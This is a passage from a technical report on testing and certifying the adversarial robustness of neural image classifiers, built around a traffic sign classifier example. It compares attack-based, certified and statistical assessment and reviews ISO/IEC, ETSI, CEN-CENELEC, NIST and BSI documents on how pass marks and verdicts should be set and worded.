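For the networks trained for proofs, the bracket is at most 3.3 points wide. For the adversarially trained ones, the study gives a certified accuracy of about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within a time limit of 1,000 seconds. By themselves, ten images only rule out a certified accuracy above about 26%.

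A buyer may have to choose between the two kinds of network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained network does better under attack and correctly classifies 73.55% of unaltered images, compared with 53.69% for the network trained for proofs. But if the pass mark were 35%, only the network trained for proofs would have been shown to meet it.

Larger models may narrow the gap. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled provably robust networks to a billion parameters and found that accuracy was still improving with size. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training data added about 5 points of certified accuracy, though they doubt the gains can continue indefinitely. They also know of no transformer, the design behind most large language models, that anyone has certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional image networks. Testers will therefore have no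 useful lower bound for many products.

### How often random changes cause failure

Some statistical methods do give a pass with a stated error rate, but they measure something else. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the probability that a random change to an input causes an error. Plain sampling is hopeless if that probability is one in a trillion, so they divide the search into stages:

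1. Draw 10,000 random changes and measure how close each one comes to causing an error.
2. Keep the closest tenth.
3. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy at random, rejecting moves that take it further from an error than the cut-off.
4. Repeat until some of the changes cause errors, or until the estimated probability falls below a chosen minimum.

Each full stage divides the probability by ten, so twelve stages reach one in a trillion. Webb and colleagues tried the method on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network. Exact verification had already shown that 172 could be violated and the rest could not. Plain random sampling missed 8 of the 172 with ten billion samples, while the staged search found a violation for every one. The staged search typically took about 3 seconds per property, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

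Tit and colleagues turned this approach into a hypothesis test. The tester chooses a critical probability and an error level, such as 1%. In theory, a model whose true failure probability is above the critical probability then passes at most 1% of the time. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) later used the network's gradients to estimate failure probabilities more efficiently.

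As with simple noise testing, though, a tiny failure probability doesn't rule out adversarial examples. Tit and colleagues tested aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a critical probability of 10^−50. Their method passed nine cases that a complete verifier had not certified, and they count all nine as false positives. On digit images at ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, the method passed 85%, while an incomplete verifier proved only 22% robust. The images that passed without being proven robust may be robust, or they may have adversarial examples that random changes almost never produce.

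At ε = 4/255, each sign image has up to about 10^2931 allowed versions, so even if only one in 10^50 caused an error, there would be up to about 10^2881 adversarial examples. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss errors that matter when there is an effective adversary. A claim based on their method therefore needs separate wording and a separate pass mark.

### What years of failed attacks are worth

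Attack evidence can be strong even when no proof is available. Networks trained to be provably robust offer one check on AutoAttack, because the proofs limit how much it can have missed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack overestimated these networks' robust accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points. This shows that a good attack can come very close to the true robust accuracy. But networks that are easy to verify are probably also easier to attack, so the result doesn't show that AutoAttack is equally accurate elsewhere.

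Zimmermann and colleagues note that, among defences without proofs, only adversarial training and its variants have withstood attacks over time. The researchers who failed to break it had shown they could find weaknesses by breaking most of the alternatives, so their failure is much stronger evidence than a supplier's own failed attack. If a public effort of this kind would have exposed 95% of bad methods, surviving it lowers the probability that a method is bad from 50% to about 5%.

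That evidence is about the method and the published models. A supplier who uses adversarial training can reasonably start with a lower p, but may have made a programming error or used unsuitable training data, and no outsider has attacked the finished product. Time since publication is a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a model, because a model can be public for years without a serious attack. An assessor should ask who tried to break it, what access they had, and what they attempted.

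A margin of 2.7 points above the pass mark after AutoAttack would have looked comfortable for a conventionally trained network, judging by RobustBench's record. The sign classifier was an exception because its scores were imbalanced, and only an attack on that model could reveal this. If the supplier retrains the classifier to repair the fault, the new version will need its own attacks, because its weights will differ from the ones tested.

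## What ISO, ETSI, European and NIST documents ask for

The standards documents available so far are useful for terms, planning and record-keeping, but they leave most decisions about the attacks to the tester. A supplier who retrains the sign classifier therefore can't rely on them to find out which attacks the next laboratory will run.

The documents also differ in legal weight. A technical report gives background and sets no requirements, so a product cannot conform to it. A standard sets requirements, usually with the word "shall", but following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. If the Official Journal of the EU lists a standard as harmonised with a law, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

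### ISO/IEC's overview of methods

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), also known as TR 24029-1, is a technical report and the first part of a series. It sorts the ways of assessing robustness into three groups:

- Statistical methods use a mathematical testing process and can give a level of confidence in the result.
- Formal methods prove a mathematical property over a whole range of inputs.
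- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

Adversarial attacks don't fit neatly into any of these groups. The empirical methods in the report are field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking, which includes leaderboards such as RobustBench. An expert's adaptive attack relies on experiments and judgement but is none of the three. A run of AutoAttack produces a percentage that looks like a statistical result but has no confidence level for robustness. A test file should therefore name the attack and its settings as well as the category, because someone who reads "statistical assessment" may assume that the figure comes with a confidence interval covering missed adversarial examples.

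The report also sets out a six-step workflow. The tester states the robustness goals and metrics, plans the tests in a written protocol, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it and decides whether the system has met the goals. This order matches the advice to specify the claim before running any attack.

If the system misses its goals, the tester returns to an earlier step and can change the metrics, among other remedies. That is sensible if the test was badly designed. But the supplier of the sign classifier could use the same step to lower the pass mark from 60% to 55% after the expert's attack reduced accuracy to 57.1%. If the supplier changes the claim, the file should show the old claim and its failure next to the new one.

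ISO/IEC states that adversarial examples are hard to fix and that known remedies work only to a certain degree. It adds that once a test has detected such an error, the system can signal a problem when it receives the associated input pattern. This is a weak repair, because even if the sign classifier stored the 56 images that the expert found and raised an alarm whenever one of them appeared, an attacker could start from the same signs and find slightly different images.

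According to ISO/IEC, the report has been public since March 2021. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, have a European edition, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). It is also a technical report, so it adds no requirements.

### The draft on statistical methods

The second part of the series, from 2023, covers formal proofs. The third, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is a draft dated 8 December 2025 that includes attack-based tests. The members' vote closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC lists the document as still under development. Its text may change, and nobody may refer to it as an International Standard until it is published.

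Two sentences at the end of the draft state that a tester can measure adversarial robustness by computing the misclassification rate of the input samples under a fixed maximum perturbation, and can create the perturbation with FGSM, PGD or other methods. The draft also names an interpretability technique, which is an unusual choice for an attack. Neither of the two sentences is a requirement, because "can" expresses a possibility.

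The sign classifier's claimed robust accuracy of at least 60% corresponds to a misclassification rate of at most 40%. The table gives the cumulative test results for the original version.

| Tests so far | Images misread, out of 1,000 | Misclassification rate | Attack success rate on the 950 images read correctly at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 240 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 20-step PGD | 348 | 34.8% | 31.4% |
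| AutoAttack | 369 | 36.9% | 33.6% |
| Longer search | 373 | 37.3% | 34.0% |
| Expert's adaptive attack | 429 | 42.9% | 39.9% |

The classifier passes with either of the two attacks that the ISO/IEC draft names. A laboratory could use FGSM alone, report a misclassification rate of 24.0% and still fully follow the draft's advice. The draft doesn't specify the number of steps, step size, loss function or number of restarts for PGD, and it doesn't mention attacks designed for a particular defence.

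The last column shows another gap in the ISO/IEC draft, which doesn't specify whether the misclassification rate of "the input samples" includes inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. If the laboratory leaves those out, even the expert's result is 39.9%, just inside the limit. The claim in the example avoids this ambiguity by counting all 1,000 images, but a supplier who cited only the draft could choose either figure.

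#### Measuring a drop in performance

Elsewhere, the draft describes adversarial testing as one way to measure a drop in performance. The tester compares performance under normal and abnormal conditions, and the system counts as robust if the drop is below a threshold. This can favour a less accurate product, because a system that performs worse in both conditions can still have the smaller drop.

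If the maximum allowed drop is 30 percentage points, the sign classifier fails, because its accuracy falls 37.9 points, from 95% to 57.1%. A second classifier that falls 25 points, from 70% to 45%, passes, although under attack it classifies 121 fewer images per 1,000 correctly. For a safety claim, it makes more sense to set a minimum for accuracy under attack and report the drop as extra information.

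#### Thresholds and missed errors

The draft is much stricter about thresholds than about attacks. The organisation must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in its documentation, taking into account the task, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. If it sets no threshold at the start of the project, it must set one during development, taking into account a baseline performance evaluation.

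Under these rules, a supplier cannot pick a pass mark after the final test, but it still has some room to fit one to the results of the baseline evaluation. It could run AutoAttack during development, get 63.1% and then set the threshold at 60%. The threshold would formally predate the assessment, but it would be based on what the model had already achieved against those attacks, not on what its users need. An assessor should ask which results the supplier had seen when it chose the threshold.

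Under the draft, the organisation treats the system as robust in that respect once the measured failure rate is below the threshold, with no allowance for errors that the test missed. This is reasonable if the test uses a fixed list of inputs, such as sentences with random typing errors, and the claim covers only inputs of that kind. In an attack-based test, however, missed errors may mean that the true failure rate is still above the threshold.

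ISO/IEC recognises this problem in another context, testing whether a machine controlled by a neural network can get into a dangerous state. The draft warns that tests can miss some sequences of actions that lead there, and that it is difficult to estimate how likely such a miss is. The same warning would apply to adversarial examples, and adding it to the passage on attacks would considerably improve the draft.

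A supplier could presumably also leave attack tests out of the plan by arguing convincingly that nobody will attack the system. ISO/IEC includes resistance to adversarial examples in its concept of robustness, and it requires organisations to identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness. But the organisation has to describe the perturbations that its system is likely to encounter, and the assessment depends on that description.

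#### Scores that don't come from attacks

The ISO/IEC draft includes methods that estimate a lower bound on the adversarial distance by applying extreme value theory to a local Lipschitz constant. CLEVER works this way, although the draft cites a different paper. The draft recommends using such methods to compare models, but not on their own as an absolute assessment of robustness. This is good advice, given CLEVER's weaknesses.

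ISO/IEC gives probability estimates a larger role. It cites the methods of Webb and colleagues and of Tit and colleagues, and has the tester compare the estimated probability of a violation with a critical value chosen beforehand. It notes that these methods, unlike some proofs, give no guarantee, but says they can explore the entire input space. They can draw samples from anywhere in that space, but a pass is evidence only about random changes and should not replace an attack when testing a claim about attackers.

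#### Testing after release

ISO/IEC calls for robustness assessments throughout a system's life, including when the network is changed for deployment. For example, a car's chip may need a version of the network with lower numerical precision, and the draft recommends checking that such a change doesn't violate the thresholds. The coarser rounding can also make the gradients useless to an attack while adversarial examples remain. The tester should therefore attack the version that runs in the car, using the original version's gradients if those work better.

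For networks that don't keep learning, organisations have to collect representative data regularly and test against the same thresholds, more often for riskier uses. When they re-evaluate a network later, they have to repeat the original verification and validation. But if the network's weights and the test images haven't changed, repeating the 2026 attacks in 2029 will give nearly the same result, even if someone has since invented a much better attack. The laboratory should therefore repeat the old attacks to detect changes in the system and add new ones to find errors that the old ones missed.

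### ETSI's table of attacks

ETSI's technical report TR 104 066 covers attacks in far more detail, explaining more than a dozen and rating each for efficiency and for the quality of the examples it produces. As with ISO/IEC's overview, nobody can conform to it. ETSI also states that it does not claim the report is technically accurate or sufficient, or that the report conforms to any law. If a supplier writes "tested in line with TR 104 066", an assessor can tell which catalogue of attacks the tester used but still doesn't know how hard the tester searched for adversarial examples.

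These are ETSI's ratings for seven attacks that have already come up.

| Attack | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | High | High | Low |
| PGD | Low | High | Medium |
| Carlini–Wagner | Low | Low | Very high |
| DeepFool | High | Low | High |
| FAB | High | Medium | Very high |
| SPSA | Low | Low | High |
| Square | Medium | Low | Medium |

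"Quality" refers to how close the altered inputs are to the originals. This matters for measuring adversarial distances, but much less for testing a claim with a fixed ε, because an example at 3.9/255 refutes robustness at 4/255 just as well as one at 1/255. PGD gets a lower rating than FAB partly because it isn't designed to minimize the change. Yet in the FAB study, PGD did better than FAB on the digit classifier at a fixed ℓ∞ limit.

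The ratings also don't vary with the model being tested. FAB is among the better-rated attacks in the table and Square among the lower-rated ones, but Square did far better than FAB on the k-winners-take-all network. A tester can use the table to assemble a varied set of attacks, but not to pick the best one. The table has no row for AutoAttack as a whole or for adaptive attacks.

ETSI leaves the perturbation limit to the tester. It says in its description of FGSM that ε should be small enough for the change to go undetected, and mentions that Goodfellow and colleagues chose 0.25 for a simple classifier. That is about 16 times the limit in the sign claim. Changing every colour value in a photograph by a quarter of the full range would be obvious, so a laboratory should not copy the number.

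#### When to stop

ETSI proposes test adequacy criteria, which measure the progress of testing and can help define when to stop. Several of them are forms of neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the test inputs have activated. The idea is borrowed from ordinary software testing, where programmers measure how much of the code their tests have run.

High coverage is poor evidence that an attack has found most of the adversarial examples. Two images can activate the same units and still get different labels, and a set of ordinary photographs could reach high coverage without any attack. ETSI's reference list includes a 2019 paper titled *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

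The stop criteria also include Lipschitz constants and measures of local and global adversarial robustness. CLEVER, for example, estimates the Lipschitz constant using extreme value theory, and ETSI calls the CLEVER score a lower boundary. ISO/IEC advises using such estimates only to compare models. This is safer than using a high score as a reason to stop attacking, because gradient masking can both make attacks fail and produce a high score.

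#### Systems that recognise the test

ETSI adds in a note that testers have to make sure a system isn't designed to recognise the adversarial examples in a test and bypass normal operation to pass. Some diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests.

The risk is greatest if the laboratory reuses its test inputs. ETSI notes that adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, and considers this a good reason to build a database of them. Such a database would make tests cheap and easy to repeat, but once suppliers know what it contains, they can train a classifier on those images or add a filter that blocks them. ISO/IEC suggests that a system could signal a problem when it detects a known pattern, which would have much the same effect even if the supplier did not intend to cheat.

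For the sign classifier, the laboratory can reduce this risk by selecting photographs the supplier has never seen and running new attacks on the exact model it will certify. Old examples are still useful for checking that a repair worked, but reusing them should not be counted as a new search.

TR 104 066 covers only the machine learning component. ETSI says testers also need to check how the component works with the rest of the system, but leaves that to other documents. The sticker attacks on commercial cars show how much component and system results can differ. ETSI's separate technical report on test methodology for machine learning systems, TR 103 910, likewise sets no requirements.

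#### A standard that requires testing

ETSI's EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, carries more weight because it is a European Standard with requirements. It sets a security baseline for AI models and systems, including generative AI, but is not intended for academics who build systems only for research.

HackerOne, which sells security testing, describes the testing requirements in its article *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. Developers have to test a system's security before release, and the organisations that operate it are expected to test it again before deployment. The tests should cover adversarial or unexpected conditions, such as manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information.

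Testing twice is useful because the operator may have added components or changed settings. But HackerOne's summary of the duty to test mentions no minimum attack, budget or success rate, so as described, even a single FGSM run on the sign classifier might count as a security test.

### European standards for the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. It sets no perturbation limit or pass mark, so suppliers and assessors are waiting for standards to provide the details.

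The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and changed the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

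The Act leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so a sign classifier built into a car would probably not have to meet Article 15 directly, but one that helps manage road traffic might. The supplier should establish whether Article 15 applies before promising conformity with any standard written for the Act.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission first asked for them by April 2025, then by August 2025, and that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, was out. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It points instead to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

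#### The cybersecurity draft

The draft most relevant to attack tests is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which is meant to support Article 15(5). CEN-CENELEC sent it out for comment on 7 May 2026 and lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, gives 15 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments in Germany. The draft is not yet harmonised, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

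Its contents list has headings for choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing and running the tests, stating assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and setting acceptance criteria. It also lists "life cycle triggers" for testing and a clause on red-team tests, in which experts play the attacker. But the four headings on adversarial testing together cover less than two pages, so they are unlikely to specify attacks and budgets for images, text and tables in any detail.

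CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its security goal, but one of the draft's general principles makes the outcome less predictable. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is necessary because some techniques can't be applied to every system. For example, there are many large networks that no verifier can handle. But a provider could also use it to avoid an expensive adaptive attack, so an assessor would have to judge whether the justification is good enough.

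The other principle is that the draft gives no guarantee against all possible attacks and aims at proportionate measures "in line with the state of the art". This accurately describes what testing can achieve, but it also means that the required strength of a test can change without any change in the text. AutoAttack was close to the state of the art for many models in 2020, but a laboratory that ran only AutoAttack on the sign classifier would have wrongly passed it.

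The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Reading a 50 sign as 60 counts as an error under the sign claim, but a supplier could argue that it isn't "significantly different". A large sticker may not be a "small perturbation" either. The draft's definition of model evasion is wider and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. A claim that refers to the standard should therefore state which errors and changes it covers.

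#### The robustness part

Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both attacks and ordinary disturbances. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. The European standards, however, put adversarial examples under cybersecurity and cover robustness in a separate series, so a supplier who looks only for a robustness standard could miss the attack tests.

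That series is still at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists Part 5, on robustness, as a project that began on 4 August 2026. It also lists a draft of Part 2, on accuracy and robustness, for January 2027, and it isn't clear how robustness will be divided between the two parts. The first high-risk duties apply less than 16 months after Part 5 began. Given the missed deadlines so far, suppliers should prepare for the possibility that Part 5 won't be ready by then, and agree on a test method with their assessor in the meantime.

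### NIST's taxonomy

NIST AI 100-2 E2025, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes defences against them. It is not a test method and sets no perturbation limit, attack budget or pass mark, so a supplier cannot sensibly claim to have "passed" it.

A tester can use it to write the threat model. For example, under its definition of white-box access, the supplier of the sign classifier could not dismiss the expert's attack as unfair on the grounds that the expert had read the source code.

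Vassilev and colleagues also support testing with adaptive attacks more clearly than ISO/IEC or ETSI do. They recount how stronger attacks defeated many published defences, and they want new defences tested against both existing attacks and attacks designed to break them. They also say that results from different papers often can't be compared because reliable benchmarks are lacking. More standardised tests would help, but they can't replace adaptive attacks.

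A contract can make these recommendations binding. The supplier and the laboratory could take the threat model from NIST, the rules on thresholds from ISO/IEC and a varied list of attacks from ETSI, then add the budget and the expert's working days themselves.

### The documents compared

| Document | Status | Content on attacks | Strength, budget and adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | Groups of methods, a test workflow and a short passage on adversarial examples | Left to the test plan |
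| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft standard; vote closed in April 2026 | Misclassification rate at a fixed limit, with FGSM and PGD as examples | No minimum settings or adaptive attacks; thresholds set in advance |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Technical report, 2024 | Descriptions and ratings of attacks; warning about systems that recognise test inputs | Adequacy criteria, but no row for adaptive attacks in the ratings |
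| ETSI EN 304 223 | European Standard; not harmonised with the AI Act | Security testing before release and before deployment | No minimum in HackerOne's summary |
| prEN 18282 | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 | Headings on adversarial testing, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria | "State of the art"; alternatives allowed with a justification |
| prEN 18229-5 | Project begun in August 2026 | No draft listed | Open |
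| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | Voluntary guidance, 2025 | Terms, types of attack and defences | Supports adaptive attacks; no budget or pass mark |

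## Reaching a verdict and wording it

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. An assessor who applied that rule to the results of the automated attacks would have passed the sign classifier, because 627 images survived and the claim requires 600. The table compares this rule with three stricter ones.

| Rule for a pass | Count for the sign classifier | Verdict | Possible errors | Main cost |
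|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks leave at least 600 images | 627 | Pass | Wrong passes | Computing time |
| Automated attacks leave at least 656 images (a safety margin of 56) | 627 | Fail | Wrong passes and wrong fails | Computing time, and good products that fail |
| Automated attacks leave at least 600 images, and so does a time-limited expert attack | 627, then 571 | Fail | Wrong passes | Nine working days of an expert |
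| A verifier certifies at least 600 images | 520 | Fail | Wrong fails | Training for provability, and good products that fail |

A fail based on adversarial examples that the laboratory has found and saved is correct, at least for the 1,000 test images. A pass based on sound proofs is also correct. The safety margin is the only rule that can err in both directions. It fails some products because of errors that nobody has found, and it passes a product if the attacks missed more errors than the margin allows for.

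The certified rule gave the right verdict here, but it would have given the same one if all 627 survivors had been robust. The supplier could still have used the 520 proofs to claim a robust accuracy of at least 52% on these images, which no later attack could refute.

### How large the margin would have to be

A margin of 28 images would have failed the sign classifier, but only because its count was close to the pass mark. If 640 images had survived the automated attacks and those attacks had missed 56 errors, the classifier would have passed with a robust accuracy of at most 58.4%. A margin is safe at any starting count only if it is at least as large as the number of errors the automated attacks missed. That number was at least 56, which nobody knew before the expert's attack.

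Past errors are one way to justify a margin. On RobustBench, a margin of 0.4 percentage points would have covered all but four of roughly a hundred CIFAR-10 entries. Those four lost about 2, 3, 7 and 11 points to better attacks, so a margin of 5.6 points would have covered only two of them. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, which included more unusual defences, the largest drop was 50.8 points. A margin that large would make a 60% claim impossible to support, because more than 100% of the images would have to survive.

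Search errors are usually small but occasionally very large, so no single margin works well. A margin of about one point seems reasonable for the small errors of an attack that basically works. The sign classifier would still have passed with that margin, which also doesn't protect against masked gradients.

The margin is more informative when compared with the number of survivors that lack a proof. Before the expert's attack, 107 of the 627 survivors had no proof. The claim would hold if at most 27 of those were vulnerable, so an assessor who passed the classifier would have been assuming that about three quarters of them were robust. The expert then broke 56 of them. The same margin would have been much safer if the verifier had certified 590 images, because only 37 survivors would have lacked a proof and the claim would still have held if 27 of those were broken.

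### Weighing the two kinds of error

Under the earlier assumptions, the probability that the classifier was below the mark was between 9% and 37.5% before the expert's attack. At 9%, passing the classifier makes sense if a wrong pass would be less than about ten times as bad as a wrong fail. At 37.5%, that limit drops to 1.7 times.

The same reasoning shows when an expert is worth the fee. Suppose a wrong pass would lead to a recall costing €2 million, and an expert who charges €15,000 finds the fault half the time. If the chance of a fault is 9%, hiring the expert prevents an average loss of €90,000. For a cheap product that nobody has much reason to attack, the expert's fee could easily exceed the cost of the errors.

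The harm an error can do depends partly on how the model's output is used. The German Federal Office for Information Security's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) rates the risk as low if a system only makes recommendations to a human expert, medium if an expert observes its decisions, and high if it acts by itself. An assessor could accept the result of an automated attack for low-risk systems and require an attack by an expert for the others, such as a traffic sign classifier that sets a car's speed.

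A laboratory should set the time limit before the expert starts. If this one had allowed five days instead of nine, the sign classifier might well have passed. The expert can stop early once the count falls below 600, which took 28 new adversarial examples in this test.

### What existing schemes require

Most existing audit and certification schemes are less specific than any of these four rules. Developers sometimes use the first. Negura's *Automating Adversarial Robustness Testing of DNN Models* recommends building attacks into the development process and passing or failing a model on a single robustness metric. This is a good way to notice that an update has made a model worse, but the developers will also be tuning the model to that metric.

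The testing company TÜV Austria comes closer to the rule with an expert attack. Its audit catalogue, described in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), requires an assessment of possible attacks and defences, and a test with state-of-the-art attacks that suit the model. If the supplier has added a defence, the auditors also assess how much robustness it contributes. The requirements on adversarial examples don't specify an attack budget, expert hours or a safety margin, so two auditors could still reach different verdicts.

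The catalogue is much stricter about sampling error. Under its rules, a system counts as not good enough until a statistical test shows otherwise. If the required accuracy is 90%, 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough, but 188 out of 200 are. For a claim of 60% on road signs in general, the same test would require 626 out of 1,000 signs to survive the attacks. The sign classifier's 627 would have narrowly passed, because the test makes no allowance for adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

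France's national testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI. According to its *Certification of processes for AI*, the standard sets no requirements for the AI function itself. Delaborde (2023) lists a documented evaluation protocol, an evaluation of robustness and separate roles for development and evaluation among the standard's key elements. A supplier could meet all of these with a classifier that has 0% robust accuracy, provided it reported that figure honestly in its documents and its customer had not required a higher one.

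The *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), calls the extent to which auditors can check robustness "an open question". The catalogue is voluntary, but providers who adopt it must analyse what a lack of robustness could lead to and take measures to improve robustness. Customers can see from the audit report what kind of robustness the service has, how far the provider ensures it and where its limits are. BSI doesn't review these reports, and warns that having one does not mean a service is robust enough for a particular use.

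BSI researchers tested traffic sign classifiers in *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021). They trained two networks on a German dataset with 43 types of sign. The network with 99.0% clean accuracy was robust to ℓ∞ changes on virtually none of the images, while the one with 97.4% was robust on about half. A buyer who went by clean accuracy would have picked the less robust network. The comparison doesn't show that higher accuracy causes fragility, because the networks also differed in design and image size.

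Berghoff and colleagues' robustness score leaves out images that the network misreads before they are altered. With this scoring, the sign classifier would pass even after the expert's attack. They tested mainly natural changes, such as rotation and poor light, and expected specialised attacks to reduce robustness further. They called for standardised test criteria with compulsory checks.

BSI has since begun work on a broader framework. *A5* (2026), an article by the security consultancy usd, reports that BSI published a draft in July 2026 and accepted comments until the end of August. The first criteria are a baseline that doesn't depend on the technology or the application, so they are unlikely to specify attacks on image classifiers.

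Germany's TÜV organisations will start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. It has three modules, and the amount of evidence required depends on the use and its risk, according to *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (manage it). Hesse (2026) adds in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that experience from three pilot projects will feed into the final test criteria. Finalising those criteria would be a good opportunity to set a minimum for attack tests.

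Aviation rules are also still being written. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a general framework for AI that assists people or works with them, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the aims of this work, links it to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so resistance to attacks should be within its scope.

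For now, a supplier who wants a meaningful verdict on robustness to attacks has to agree on the acceptance rule with the laboratory. A certificate from one of these schemes doesn't replace that agreement.

### A report that a second laboratory can check

The report should contain enough detail for another laboratory to confirm every failure and repeat every automated search. For the sign classifier, it would contain the following.

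| Item | What the laboratory records |
|---|---|
| Claim | Full wording, the date it was fixed and any results the supplier had already seen |
| Model | A digital fingerprint of the released files, including preprocessing and numerical precision |
| Test images | All 1,000 images with their labels, and how the laboratory drew them |
| Attacks | Code, software versions, losses, step sizes and the random seeds |
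| Budget | About 417,000 passes for each survivor of the automated attacks, plus the passes used by the expert |
| Result for each image | 50 misread at the start, 379 broken, 520 certified, 51 undecided |
| Adversarial examples | The exact values of all 379, with the attack that found each one |
| Proofs | The verifier, its version and its settings |
| Checks on the attack | All results, including failed checks and any the laboratory had to modify |
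| Expert work | Nine working days, the access given, and every idea tried |

Seeds are the numbers that determine a program's random choices. With the same seeds, the second laboratory should get almost the same counts, though graphics processors can round sums differently between runs.

The row on checks should include results that turned out to be misleading, with the reason. For instance, a reader who saw only the 98% score on planted adversarial examples would trust the automated result too much.

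Because some of this material could help an attacker, the laboratory can put the attack code and the adversarial examples in a confidential annex and publish the rest, as long as a second laboratory can see everything. Omitting the budget or the failed checks from the public version would protect only the supplier.

### Wording the result

Suppose the laboratory had stopped after the automated attacks. An accurate statement would have been:

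> We attacked version 1.0 of the classifier on 1,000 images that we drew at random before testing. The automated attacks listed in the annex had full access to the model and could make ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The classifier still labelled 627 images correctly. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 62.7%, and proofs show that it is at least 52.0%. These results neither refute nor prove the claim of 60%. We did not include an attack designed by an expert for this version.

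A supplier might prefer this version:

> Independent tests confirm that the classifier is 62.7% robust against adversarial attacks and exceeds the required 60%.

After the expert's attack, every sentence in the laboratory's statement is still true, because it describes only what these tests covered, what they found and what follows from that. The supplier's statement was false from the start, although nobody could show it before the attack. It presents an upper bound as the actual value and treats the failure of a few attacks as confirmation that all attacks would fail. It also leaves out the distance, the limit and the version, so a buyer can't tell which changes it covers.

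A certificate that used only the word "pass" would have the same problem. If a scheme uses the word, the certificate should define it, for example as "the stated attacks did not refute the claim".

A failure allows stronger wording:

> Version 1.0 does not meet the claim. We found adversarial examples for 379 of the 1,000 test images, and the classifier got another 50 wrong with no perturbation. Its robust accuracy on these images is at most 57.1%, below the required 60%.

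This doesn't need a sentence about undiscovered attacks, since a better attack could only lower the figure.

### How long a verdict lasts

A better attack can change what is known about a model's robust accuracy, even though the true value stays the same for the same model and test images. The Federal Office for Information Security warns in its 2022 study that new attacks may undermine its own advice, and encourages readers to reassess that advice continuously.

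A fixed schedule alone is a poor basis for deciding when to retest. LNE audits certified companies after 12 and 24 months and renews the certificate after three years. This schedule seems reasonable for checking whether a company still follows its processes, but a new attack could make a robustness verdict obsolete within a week.

A better certificate would state the version number of the attack suite. If the laboratory adds the expert's attack, which raises the wrong label's score first, to the next version, it can retest every product that has a valid certificate. It needs to run the new attack only on the images that survived the earlier attacks. If the number of surviving images for a product falls below its pass mark, the laboratory withdraws the certificate and informs the buyers.

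Outsiders should also be able to get a certificate withdrawn. If the classifier had received a certificate with 627 survivors, anyone who submitted valid adversarial examples for 28 of them would have refuted the claim. The laboratory would only have to check the distances and the labels. Outsiders need the test images to do this, so the laboratory could publish them after issuing the certificate and draw new ones for the next version.

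When a model changes, its old results no longer apply. Schweighofer and colleagues write that a certified model will generally lose its certificate after unwarranted changes. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a project that aims for partial, continuous recertification, on the grounds that one-time assessments are too static and expensive for products with frequent updates. Little from an attack test can safely be carried over, because each new version needs a new search.

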